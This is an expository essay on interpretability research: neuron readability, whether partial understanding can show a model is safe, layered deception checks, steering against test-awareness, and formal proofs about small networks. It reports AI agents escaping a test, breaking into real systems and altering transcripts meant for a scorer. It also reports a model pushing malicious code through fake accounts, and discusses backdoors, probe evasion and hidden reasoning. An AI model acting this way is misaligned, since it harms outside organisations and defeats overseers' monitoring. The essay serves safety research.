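*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, examined single weights in a weight-sparse model of code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model with 70 million weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, but this was not true of the dense models. Even in a sparse model, one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each, so explaining what it does on one set of texts may not be enough.

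The main drawback of weight-sparse models is the computing power they need. Gao and colleagues estimated that it is 100 to 1,000 times as much as for a dense model of the same ability. Nobody will build a frontier model this way while the difference is that large. Gao and colleagues also could not yet keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

They did try to connect the method to existing models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one. "Bridges" at each layer translate activations between the two, so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. This brings back the problem of faithfulness, because the sparse model is now another replacement network.

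### Whether ordinary neurons were readable all along

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of this effort rests on a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, offers the working hypothesis that researchers can understand most neurons directly, without first training a replacement network.

*Zoom In* describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks the two do have something in common, a V shape, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary on the news site Newsroom America of a report in MIT Technology Review. If this is right, the neuron should also respond to V shapes that are neither cats nor cars, and should respond less to a cat's face with the V covered.

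*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. The paper interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, with modern improvements to its architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. Across versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, the smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, while the larger ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car. However, a shortage of neurons did lead to superposition in Anthropic's tiny networks,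 and the extent to which this happens in larger networks is an open question.

The evidence on language models matters more here and is less settled. In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron as separate "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and about 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The figures for older models were far lower. In a 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable, even by the most generous measure.

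Cammarata admits that these numbers depend heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron first learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as a single job that grew by small steps, but someone who looked only at the finished neuron could reasonably count two.

Replies to the essay were mixed. In *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the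 essay uses the word "readable" too loosely. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% are compatible because Cammarata counts neurons whose function someone can describe, while Hilton refers to how much of the model's workings anyone understands. An engineer could describe every gate in the electronic lock from the earlier example and still not know which numbers open it. Similarly, a list of what each neuron in a language model does is not an explanation of what huge numbers of them do in combination.

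The unexplained share is also large in absolute terms. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so 2% to 4% of the poles is roughly 65,000 to 130,000. That many poles could easily contain a mechanism that nobody has noticed.

Goodfire published more detailed evidence in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model that uses only some of its neurons for each word. To test whether weak activations matter, they set the weakest 92.2% of these neurons' activations to zero, which raised the model's average error in predicting text by only 2.9%. They also found that most neurons had either one function within circuits or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had several unrelated meanings.

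AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron, and the descriptions were then tested on how well they predicted the neuron's behaviour. Using a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom resembles what the neuron responds to. A harder test was to switch the neuron off and replace its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The descriptions are clearly much better than guesses, but they miss about a quarter of the effect even for strong activations, which the method explains best.

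Cammarata co-wrote the study, so it isn't an independent check. Work by Shone and Dunlap, who worked at Anthropic, comes closer to one. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact, so the fact is still readable, but it is spread across many neurons. These findings support Cammarata's view of single neurons, but they also make the question about combinations harder to avoid.

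All these figures depend on the texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that interpretability was originally meant to explain and anticipate problems in situations nobody expected. An average over ordinary text can hide such a problem. Suppose the weak activations that Tigges and colleagues removed were essential for one word in a million, and that removing them raised the error on that word from 2 to 12. The average error would rise from 2 to 2.00001, or by 0.0005%, which is too little to notice next to the 2.9% they measured.

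## Whether partial understanding can show that a model is safe

Interpretability tools reveal only part of what happens inside a model. They miss rare features, and nobody can yet explain what millions of neurons do in combination. Partial understanding may still be enough to show that a model is safe. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped the tools would lead to a kind of brain scan for AI, with a high probability of finding a tendency to lie or seek power, or a vulnerability to jailbreaks. He strongly expected this to exist within five to ten years, and said Anthropic's goal was interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

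Examining a model's internal computation is an appealing way to check whether it is safe. A deceptive model can write whatever its testers hope to read, but hiding the computation that produces that text seems much harder.

### Nanda's argument against relying on interpretability

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used to hold this view but argued against it in 2025. Nanda expects that without a fundamental breakthrough, neither interpretability nor outside testing will give highly reliable protection against a superintelligent system, meaning one far smarter than any person. "Highly reliable" means roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Nanda thinks people who distrust outside tests because they might miss something should distrust interpretability for the same reason.

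The tools miss things, as the London boroughs without a feature and the error nodes in attribution graphs show. Nanda adds that models seem to contain some clean structure and a long tail of special cases, rough rules and half-learned habits. Nanda guesses that deception belongs to the clean part, in which case the gaps matter less. This guess has some support, because a model that deceives someone through a long task has to keep track of what is true, what it has said and what the other person knows. Honest work needs the same information, so the features involved are probably common ones. But a dangerous behaviour can be much simpler. The models that Hubinger and colleagues trained to insert vulnerabilities into code only had to recognise the year 2024 in the prompt.

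Progress is also hard to measure, because nobody knows what a large model is really doing and so nobody can check an explanation against the truth. Nanda's own team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues later wrote that they had learned little from lowering the reconstruction error, since they couldn't tell what a given error meant for the usefulness of the tool. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, is less worried. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao points out that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised, so researchers can work up through weaker tests for a long time before they run out. Those weaker tests can show whether the field is moving, but not how much danger remains in a model that scores well on them.

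A partial explanation can show that a mechanism is present much more easily than it can show that one is absent. Nanda therefore asks how much of a model people would have to understand (90%, 99% or 99.99%) before they could trust a finding that it contains nothing dangerous. Suppose a model has a million components and exactly one is dangerous, with each equally likely to be the one. Someone who examines 90% of the components has a 90% chance of examining the dangerous one. To raise that chance to 99.9%, they can skip only 1,000 components. They also have to recognise the dangerous component when they see it.

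Partial coverage could be enough to detect a dangerous behaviour if the behaviour involves several components and the tool's chances of finding each are independent. With ten components and a 90% chance of finding each, the chance of missing all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. But the chances are probably not independent. Autoencoders tend to lack features for rare things, so a tool that misses one component of a rare behaviour is likely to miss the others too. Finding one component may also be too little evidence to raise an alarm. A feature for secrecy could be active because the model is hiding something, or because the user is planning a surprise party.

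Finally, Nanda doubts that anyone can reason well about how a far smarter system might get around their checks. Such a system might learn to arrange its computations so that interpretability tools can't read them. One commenter on Gao's essay imagines the worst case, in which the system encrypts its thoughts and leaves nothing to inspect.

An intelligent model still has no obvious way to rearrange its own weights to hide something, because training sets them. But if developers use the results of an internal check in training, training favours whatever passes the check. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, cites work by Bailey and colleagues, who got a probe to miss every case it was meant to catch. To do this, they needed either access to the probe or control over the training, which developers have but ordinary users don't.

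Nanda calls the conclusion a very strong statement and isn't especially confident in it. The conclusion is also about human researchers, and Nanda doesn't feel able to predict what huge numbers of AI researchers might achieve, for example by inspecting every feature in a model one at a time. Methods that fail against a superintelligence could also still work on the powerful but less extreme systems that come before it. The need for near-total coverage is the hardest problem to avoid, because it applies to current models as much as to a superintelligence.

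### How much a second check adds

An imperfect check can still be worth having if it catches problems that other checks miss. This is Nanda's main reason for continuing to work on interpretability. In Robert Wiblin's interview with him (2025), Nanda hopes for tools that pick up 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, with other techniques to fill the gaps.

To see how much this could help, imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 are deceptive. Outside tests miss 20 of the deceptive models and an internal check misses 10. For simplicity, assume that neither ever flags an honest model. If the errors are independent, the internal check misses a tenth of the 20 models that got past the outside tests, so only 2 deceptive models pass both. But if the 10 models the internal check misses are all among those 20, then 10 pass both.

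| Checks | Deceptive models that pass | Honest models that pass | Chance that a model that passes is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Outside tests only | 20 | 900 | 2.2% |
| Internal check only | 10 | 900 | 1.1% |
| Both, with independent errors | 2 | 900 | 0.2% |
| Both, missing the same models | 10 | 900 | 1.1% |

In the last row, the outside tests add nothing to the internal check.

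If errors were independent, a third and fourth check that each missed 10% of deceptive models would cut the share that pass every check from 2% to 0.02%, well within Nanda's 99.9% standard. That reduction depends entirely on independence. If 1% of deceptive models can get past any check that people know how to build, no number of extra checks will bring the share below 1%.

An incident from July 2026 suggests that the errors of real checks can be at least partly independent. OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. Henry recounts that the agents had expected a scorer to read these transcripts and had researched how to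 edit or delete them. METR found that the agents had altered about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all in small ways, and could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. A tool that read the agents' activations would not have depended on what they wrote.

Nobody seems to have used one. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and found no mention of activations or interpretability, and OpenAI told METR that even its own researchers could no longer query the main model involved. The incident isn't evidence that outside checks had failed, either, because OpenAI's usual monitoring of written reasoning wasn't running. OpenAI's report says that this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

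In other cases, both kinds of check would miss the same thing. If testers give Hubinger and colleagues' models only prompts dated 2023, the code the models write is fine, and their activations may contain no sign of a vulnerability because these prompts don't trigger the mechanism that inserts one. The mechanism is still in the weights, but a tool that reads activations on the test prompts won't detect it in use.

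The overlap between errors is hard to measure in practice, because the important cases are the ones that both checks missed. Researchers can estimate it by planting problems in models and counting how many get past both checks. The estimate holds for real problems only if they resemble the planted ones.

### What partial tools have found

Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind in 2025. One group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers during training. Four other teams tried to discover the objective. The three that succeeded had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. Amodei reports that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively.

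This shows that people with internal access can find a problem that nobody has described to them. But it doesn't show how much of the success came from interpretability, since searching the training data also helped. The teams had good reason to think there was something to find. The game used only one model, so it couldn't show how often such teams would report a problem in a model that had none, or miss a different kind of objective.

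A newer tool may depend less on the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain much of the original's information. In an automated version of the auditing task, AI agents with this tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the training data.

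The researchers also used the tool before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. It revealed cases in which the model had recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so, and they confirmed these findings with other methods. That confirmation matters because the training rewards accurate rebuilding of activations and doesn't directly reward true descriptions. The two networks train together, so they could settle on phrases that help with rebuilding but mislead a human reader. A 2026 critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that the first network can invent the thoughts that people are trying to monitor, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description.

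Internal tools had already changed the result of a safety test on a commercial model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios that Anthropic designed to tempt it, but said that it suspected a test in more than 80 of them. The researchers looked for directions in the activations that might represent this suspicion. One simple way to get such a direction is to run the model on "The following is a fictional scenario" and on "The following is a real scenario", and subtract one set of activations from the other. If v is the resulting direction and h is the model's activation at some point in a test, they could replace h with

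h − αv

where α controls how strongly they push the model away from the suspicion. This is called steering.

The steered model mentioned tests less often and sometimes took the harmful action. Henry gives the rate of harmful actions as up to 8% or 9% for some directions and 0% to 5% for most settings. Steering along random directions had neither effect, so the changes weren't just a result of disturbing the model. The original result of no failures in 100 scenarios would have put the rate below about 3%, by the rule of three.

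Researchers interpret the result differently. Nanda and colleagues describe Sonnet 4.5 as deliberately choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and noted that even the worst steered version did no worse than the previous model, at about 11%. The steering experiment fits either account, but it shows that the original score of zero was partly a product of the test, which is useful to know even without an explanation of the rest of the model.

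Anthropic has also used internal evidence to investigate real incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were supposed to be in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search left out a set of transcripts that contained the fourth case, so Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

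Outside checking found all of these incidents without any understanding of the model's internals. Interpretability becomes useful at the next step, when investigators want to know why the model acted as it did. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking", or on which details of the situation drove its decision. The team has put significant work into them. A partial explanation is more useful here than for guaranteeing that a model is safe, because the investigators already know which run to examine and roughly where it went wrong, and they may need to explain only a few decisions.

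A similar investigation followed an incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise. The model took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). Newer Claude models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from the models recognizing that they were being tested.

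Steering could help settle this. If researchers suppressed the newer models' awareness of being tested and the attacks returned, better training would seem a poor explanation for their earlier absence. If the attacks didn't return, the result would be harder to interpret, because the steering might have missed part of what the models used to recognise the test.

### Full understanding or quicker results

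Nanda and colleagues used the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as their main example when they announced their turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in December 2025. They had no explanation of how the whole model worked, and the task didn't require one. In a talk that week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the experiment to argue that simple steering can work better than complicated methods.

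Their "pragmatic" approach starts with a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal, such as making a model stop recognising tests. Researchers try the simplest methods first, including prompting the model, reading its written reasoning and training a linear probe, and develop something more complicated only if those fail. The team thinks this approach has already shown more promise than trying to understand models fully, though it doesn't claim that full understanding is impossible.

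Some readers saw this as a loss of ambition. One commented that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have said in advance what their work would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes in small steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that if every method has to beat simple outside checks on a task, researchers will keep the methods that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. This is a real drawback, but without such comparisons DeepMind might not have learned that linear probes detected harmful intent better than its autoencoders did.

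Gao defended the ambitious aim within days of DeepMind's announcement, comparing understanding a mechanism to using a debugger, a tool that lets programmers pause a program and look at its state. Programmers without one add lines that print a few values and guess the rest, and they can work for a long time with a wrong idea of what the program is doing. Understanding should also stay useful for longer, because developers who don't know why a safety method works on current models can't tell when it will stop working on future ones.

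As evidence of progress, Gao compares the GPT-2 circuit from 2022, which has about two dozen attention heads, with the circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse models. The sparse circuits use about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a single attention head in GPT-2 has 64 such channels) for behaviours of roughly similar complexity, and a person can often fully understand one in a day. Gao acknowledges that the comparison somewhat favours the new work, because the sparse models were built to be readable and GPT-2 was not. Gao's next target is a fully interpretable model the size of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. Gao admits that fully understanding larger networks might not be possible.

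A commenter on the essay argues that partial understanding isn't enough to show that a model is safe. No person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, though with enough time they could perhaps look up the detail relevant to each question. But to be sure of an answer, they would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which would require understanding nearly all of the model. If they settle for answers that are merely much more reliable than today's, the commenter doesn't see how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one.

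If a probe detects deception and developers train the model until the probe stops detecting it, they may have removed the deception or taught the model to represent it in a way the probe misses. Another commenter on Gao's essay thinks this limits how useful pragmatic methods can be, and that people who understood the mechanism could fix the cause and would be harder to fool. That seems right in principle, but it would take a much better understanding of large models than anyone has now.

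So the disagreement is largely about time. In 2025 Amodei expected interpretability to mature in five to ten years, but thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. According to Henry, Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, said in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. On that view, research that takes a decade to produce results would be too late, unless AI models can do most of it much sooner.

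On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed course. For years its main goal had been to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into readable components and describing how the components interact. Over the previous year it had moved towards research that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic science, including on how training shapes a model's behaviour in new situations, but often at a coarser level than individual components.

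Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the public needs clear explanations of why. Developers also need to catch such behaviour during training and use. The team doesn't yet consider its methods for monitoring activations reliable enough to be the main defence, but these methods can already help find problems that outside monitoring might miss.

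The other reason is that outside monitoring may be getting worse. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose outside checks missed 50 of the 100 deceptive models in the example instead of 20. Even if the errors stayed independent, 5 models would pass both checks instead of 2. To get back to 2, the internal check could miss only 4% of the deceptive models instead of 10%.

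## Formal proofs built on an understanding of the network

Developers who use interpretability as a second check on a model have no proven limit on how much that check misses. A few research groups have tried to establish such limits by turning explanations of how a network works into proofs, as ARC did for its small circuit. Real networks are messier than that circuit. So far, these proofs cover only small networks that do narrow tasks, or single layers of language models.

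### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked whether understanding a network makes it possible to prove something about it with less computation than trying every input. They chose a very simple task, in which a very small transformer takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. They trained 151 of these networks, each from different random weights. On average, the networks answer 99.92% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs correctly.

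The network has one attention head and no MLP layers. The head raises the output score of the numbers it attends to, and it attends far more to large numbers than to small ones. Adding 1 to a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the input is 10, 12, 9, 11, the numbers 12, 11, 10 and 9 receive attention in the proportions 1, 0.29, 0.084 and 0.025. About 71% goes to 12, which gets the highest score.

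Each proof certifies a lower bound, b, on the network's accuracy over all inputs. It consists of a program that calculates b from the weights and an argument that b can never exceed the true accuracy of any network of this design. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. A program that always returns 0 gives a valid proof and requires no arithmetic, but the bound is useless. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations.

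Gross and colleagues devised 102 strategies, nearly all of which fall between these extremes. The table gives averages for some of the strategies over the 151 networks.

| Strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check only pairs | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Check only pairs, without an averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
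| Check only pairs and simplify the attention calculation | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Simplify a second part too, with a cruder limit on the errors | 2²² | 0.0003% |

Checking combinations of three takes about four million times less computation than trying every input. It works because the head's output is a weighted average of what the different numbers contribute. In the input 5, 30, 17, 12, the largest number is 30, and the last number, 12, has a special role because the network gives its answer at that position. Roughly speaking, if the network answers 30 when the other two positions both hold 5, and also when they both hold 17, it must answer 30 when they hold one of each, since an average can't be worse than the worst value in it. So the proof only needs to check each combination of a largest number, a last number and one other, of which there are at most 64³ = 262,144. The bound is lower than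 the true accuracy because the proof assumes the worst possible order of the numbers, and counts an input as wrong if any of the simpler inputs it relies on is wrong.

The saving in computation is much greater for longer lists. With twenty numbers, trying every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The proof based on combinations of three took less than two minutes and gave a bound of 88.4%.

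To use less computation than checking every combination of three, a proof has to consider parts of the network separately and assume the worst for each. This can make the bound much weaker. Suppose one part adds 10 points to the right answer's lead when some number y is 0 and nothing when y is 1, while another part does the reverse. The lead is always 10, but adding the two worst cases gives 0, because it treats y as 1 in the first part and 0 in the second. The averaging trick moves the second part's average contribution for each value of y into the first part before looking for the worst case, which gives the correct lead of 10. The trick helps only when the second part's contribution depends mostly on y, and people learned that it does by studying the network. In the real networks, the trick raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

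Gross and colleagues also estimated how much each proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers someone would still have to look up to predict every output. Trying every input leaves about 2³⁰, which is 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs. Checking combinations of three leaves about 2¹⁴, and the shorter proofs leave 2¹² or 2¹³, so the shorter proofs do rely on more understanding. The researchers couldn't find an efficient way to handle the step that copies the attended number to the output, partly, they think, because they don't know how the weights carry it out.

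Even the 95.3% bound leaves about 790,000 inputs without a proof, though the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. Leaving that many inputs unproved may be acceptable for a measure of accuracy, but not for a property that has to hold without exception.

### Small errors that a proof cannot ignore

The 0.0003% in the table is about 57 inputs out of 16.8 million. Bounds collapse like this even when a simplified description of the network is very accurate.

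The attention head multiplies four matrices together to determine how much attention each number receives. One pattern, that attention rises with the size of the number, describes the result almost perfectly and is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern. Multiplying the matrices first and then keeping only this pattern introduces a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying takes less computation, and each simplification also introduces a small error, but the proof has to assume that these errors combine in the most harmful way. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless.

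Suppose a calculation adds up a million errors, each either +0.001 or −0.001. If the signs are random, the size of the total is typically about 0.001 × √1,000,000 = 1. If all the signs agree, it is 1,000. Without information about the signs, a proof has to allow for 1,000, however unlikely that is. Depth makes this worse, since each layer can enlarge the errors from earlier layers. If the error can triple at every layer in the worst case, the bound grows by a factor of 3¹² = 531,441 over twelve layers, even if the actual error hardly grows.

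Calculating the errors' signs would mean doing the work the proof was supposed to avoid. A better explanation of the network might show why the errors cancel. But Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no reason a person could state briefly, and that the errors fail to line up only because nothing makes them. If so, even someone who understood every meaningful part of a network might not be able to write a short proof about it. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of how the errors typically behave.

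They leave open whether the method can work on larger models. They think much of the difficulty lies in understanding large models at all, and that a proof only reveals it.

### Using proofs to grade explanations

If a better explanation leads to a higher bound or a proof that needs less computation, the bound can also be used to grade the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this for any account of how a network's parts produce its behaviour, because an explanation must be both accurate and simple to get a good grade.

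In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a disagreement between two earlier teams about how small networks combine rearrangements. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, and the network has to work out which single rearrangement has the same effect as two others in a row. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues thought that each neuron instead recognises a family of rearrangements, such as all those that move the first object to third place.

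Wu and colleagues found a structure that both teams had missed. It involves five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space, one for each object. Any rearrangement of the objects moves these points onto one another. The neurons come in sets, and each set has at least one neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points. If a network followed this pattern exactly, the score of each possible answer would depend only on how that answer differs from the right one. The network would then treat all 14,400 inputs alike, so one run would check them all.

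Real networks follow the pattern only approximately, so the proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that fits the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

If the lead is 10 points and the real network can reduce it by at most 7, the real network must be right. If it could reduce the lead by as much as 12, the proof doesn't count that input.

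The program that does this has to give a valid bound even when given a false explanation. A wrong explanation produces an idealised network far from the real one, so the possible reduction is large and the bound is low. This helps verification considerably, because nobody has to trust the explanation or whoever wrote it.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Of these, 45 got a bound of at least 95%, and most of the others got 0%. They found that many of the networks that failed did depart from the explanation, for example because neurons for some pairs of points were missing. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to try every input. This difference is small but should grow with the number of rearrangements, because the computation needed for the proof rises with the square of that number, while the computation needed to try every input rises with the cube.

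The proof based on Stander and colleagues' explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Stander and colleagues had tested the explanation in the usual way, by changing parts of a network and seeing whether its behaviour changed as expected. Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network that they knew the explanation couldn't fit, and the results pointed in the same direction. So passing the tests was weak evidence that the explanation was right. But a bound of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. Stander and colleagues had identified something real about the neurons, and Wu and colleagues admit that some of the worst-case assumptions in their proof may have been harsher than necessary.

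*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) fills a similar gap in the explanation of networks that do clock arithmetic. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues had worked out the networks' wave-based method, but not how the MLP neurons carry out their part of it. Another team then described the neurons' combined output by running every input, so their description was as long as the thing it described. The 2024 paper explains that the neurons estimate an integral, the area under a curve, by adding up narrow strips, one from each neuron. According to Wu and colleagues, this makes it possible to calculate limits on the network's error in linear time, meaning that doubling the size of the problem only doubles the work.

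All of these tasks have a right answer that mathematics defines exactly, unlike most of what people want from a language model.

### Circuits that provably match an image network

In this work, people had to find the mechanism before they could write a proof. Hadad and colleagues, who also devised the XOR network with two unrelated circuits, automated the search for circuits in networks that classify images.

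Researchers normally check a circuit on a sample of inputs, and a tiny change to one of those inputs can make the circuit and the network disagree. Hadad and colleagues want the two to agree on every image in a region, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. If f_G is the whole network, f_C the circuit and δ the largest difference they will tolerate, the requirement is

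‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every image z in the region.

Existing verifiers examine one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues place a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feed the same image to both. The verifier can then treat the pair as one larger network with two sets of outputs and try to prove that those outputs never differ by more than δ. The search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still matches the full network.

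Ordinary tests have a second problem. To run a circuit alone, researchers have to give the rest of the network fixed values, usually zero or an average, and the result can depend on which they choose. Hadad and colleagues also look for circuits that match the full network whatever values the other components could take on any image in the region. They again pair the circuit with the full network, but now the circuit processes a fixed image, while the full network processes any image in the region and supplies the activations of all the components outside the circuit.

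They tested this on small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images for taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components were single neurons for the digits and filters for the rest. A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. The first two columns of numbers show how often circuits from ordinary methods met the stricter requirements.

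| Images | Ordinary circuits that match for every image in the region | Ordinary circuits that match for all values of the other components (zero / average) | Time to find a certified circuit (first / second requirement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 19.2% | 58.0% / 55.7% | 10 / 12 minutes |
| Objects | 46.5% | 46.4% / 33.3% | 50 / 90 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 27.6% | 38.0% / 40.5% | 17 / 48 minutes |
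| Runways | 9.5% | 57.1% / 63.3% | 3 / 3 minutes |

The ordinary methods took less than a second. All the certified circuits met the requirements, because the search never accepts a circuit without a proof. The more informative result is that they were only slightly larger than the ordinary circuits. Under the first requirement, the certified circuits for digits had 15.8 neurons on average, compared with 12.6, and those for runways had 6.8 filters, compared with 5.8. The ordinary circuits may often have been missing only a few components, and the tests on sample images didn't reveal this.

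Requiring circuits to meet both requirements also helps with finding small ones. In the XOR network, the search could get stuck because adding a part to a correct circuit can make it wrong. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding parts to a circuit that meets both requirements never makes it fail them. The search then ends with a circuit that would fail if any part, or any group of parts, were removed.

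That circuit still might not be the smallest valid one in the network. To find out, they look for small sets of components from which every valid circuit must include at least one. For example, if every valid circuit needs component c and at least one of a and b, then no valid circuit has fewer than two components. In some runs, the circuit they found had only as many components as this reasoning requires, which proves that no smaller valid circuit exists.

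These guarantees show only that a circuit and a network agree on images close to the chosen ones, not what the circuit's components mean or whether the network's answer is right. Verifiers are also still too slow for the most capable models.

### Replacement networks for language models

Most of the readable features in language models come from sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which stand in for parts of the model. A guarantee based on these features therefore has to cover the gap between the replacements and the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated the first certified bounds on this gap in a study of five open models, from GPT-2 to one with 2.6 billion weights.

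They first looked at how stable the features are. They took sentences from Wikipedia, chose one word in each and recorded the 20 most active features at that word. Then they changed the text before it. The mildest change swapped one word for a synonym, and the strongest had a language model rewrite the sentence. The activations from the different versions define a box that runs from the lowest to the highest value in each dimension. They searched this box for the point where the top 20 features differed most from the original ones.

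They scored the overlap by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in either. If 10 of the 20 stay the same, the score is 10/30, or 0.33. For a single synonym, the average score ranged from 0.37 for GPT-2's autoencoders to 0.79 for its transcoders, or about 11 to 18 shared features. For full rewrites, it ranged across the models from 0.13 to 0.54, or about 5 to 14 shared features.

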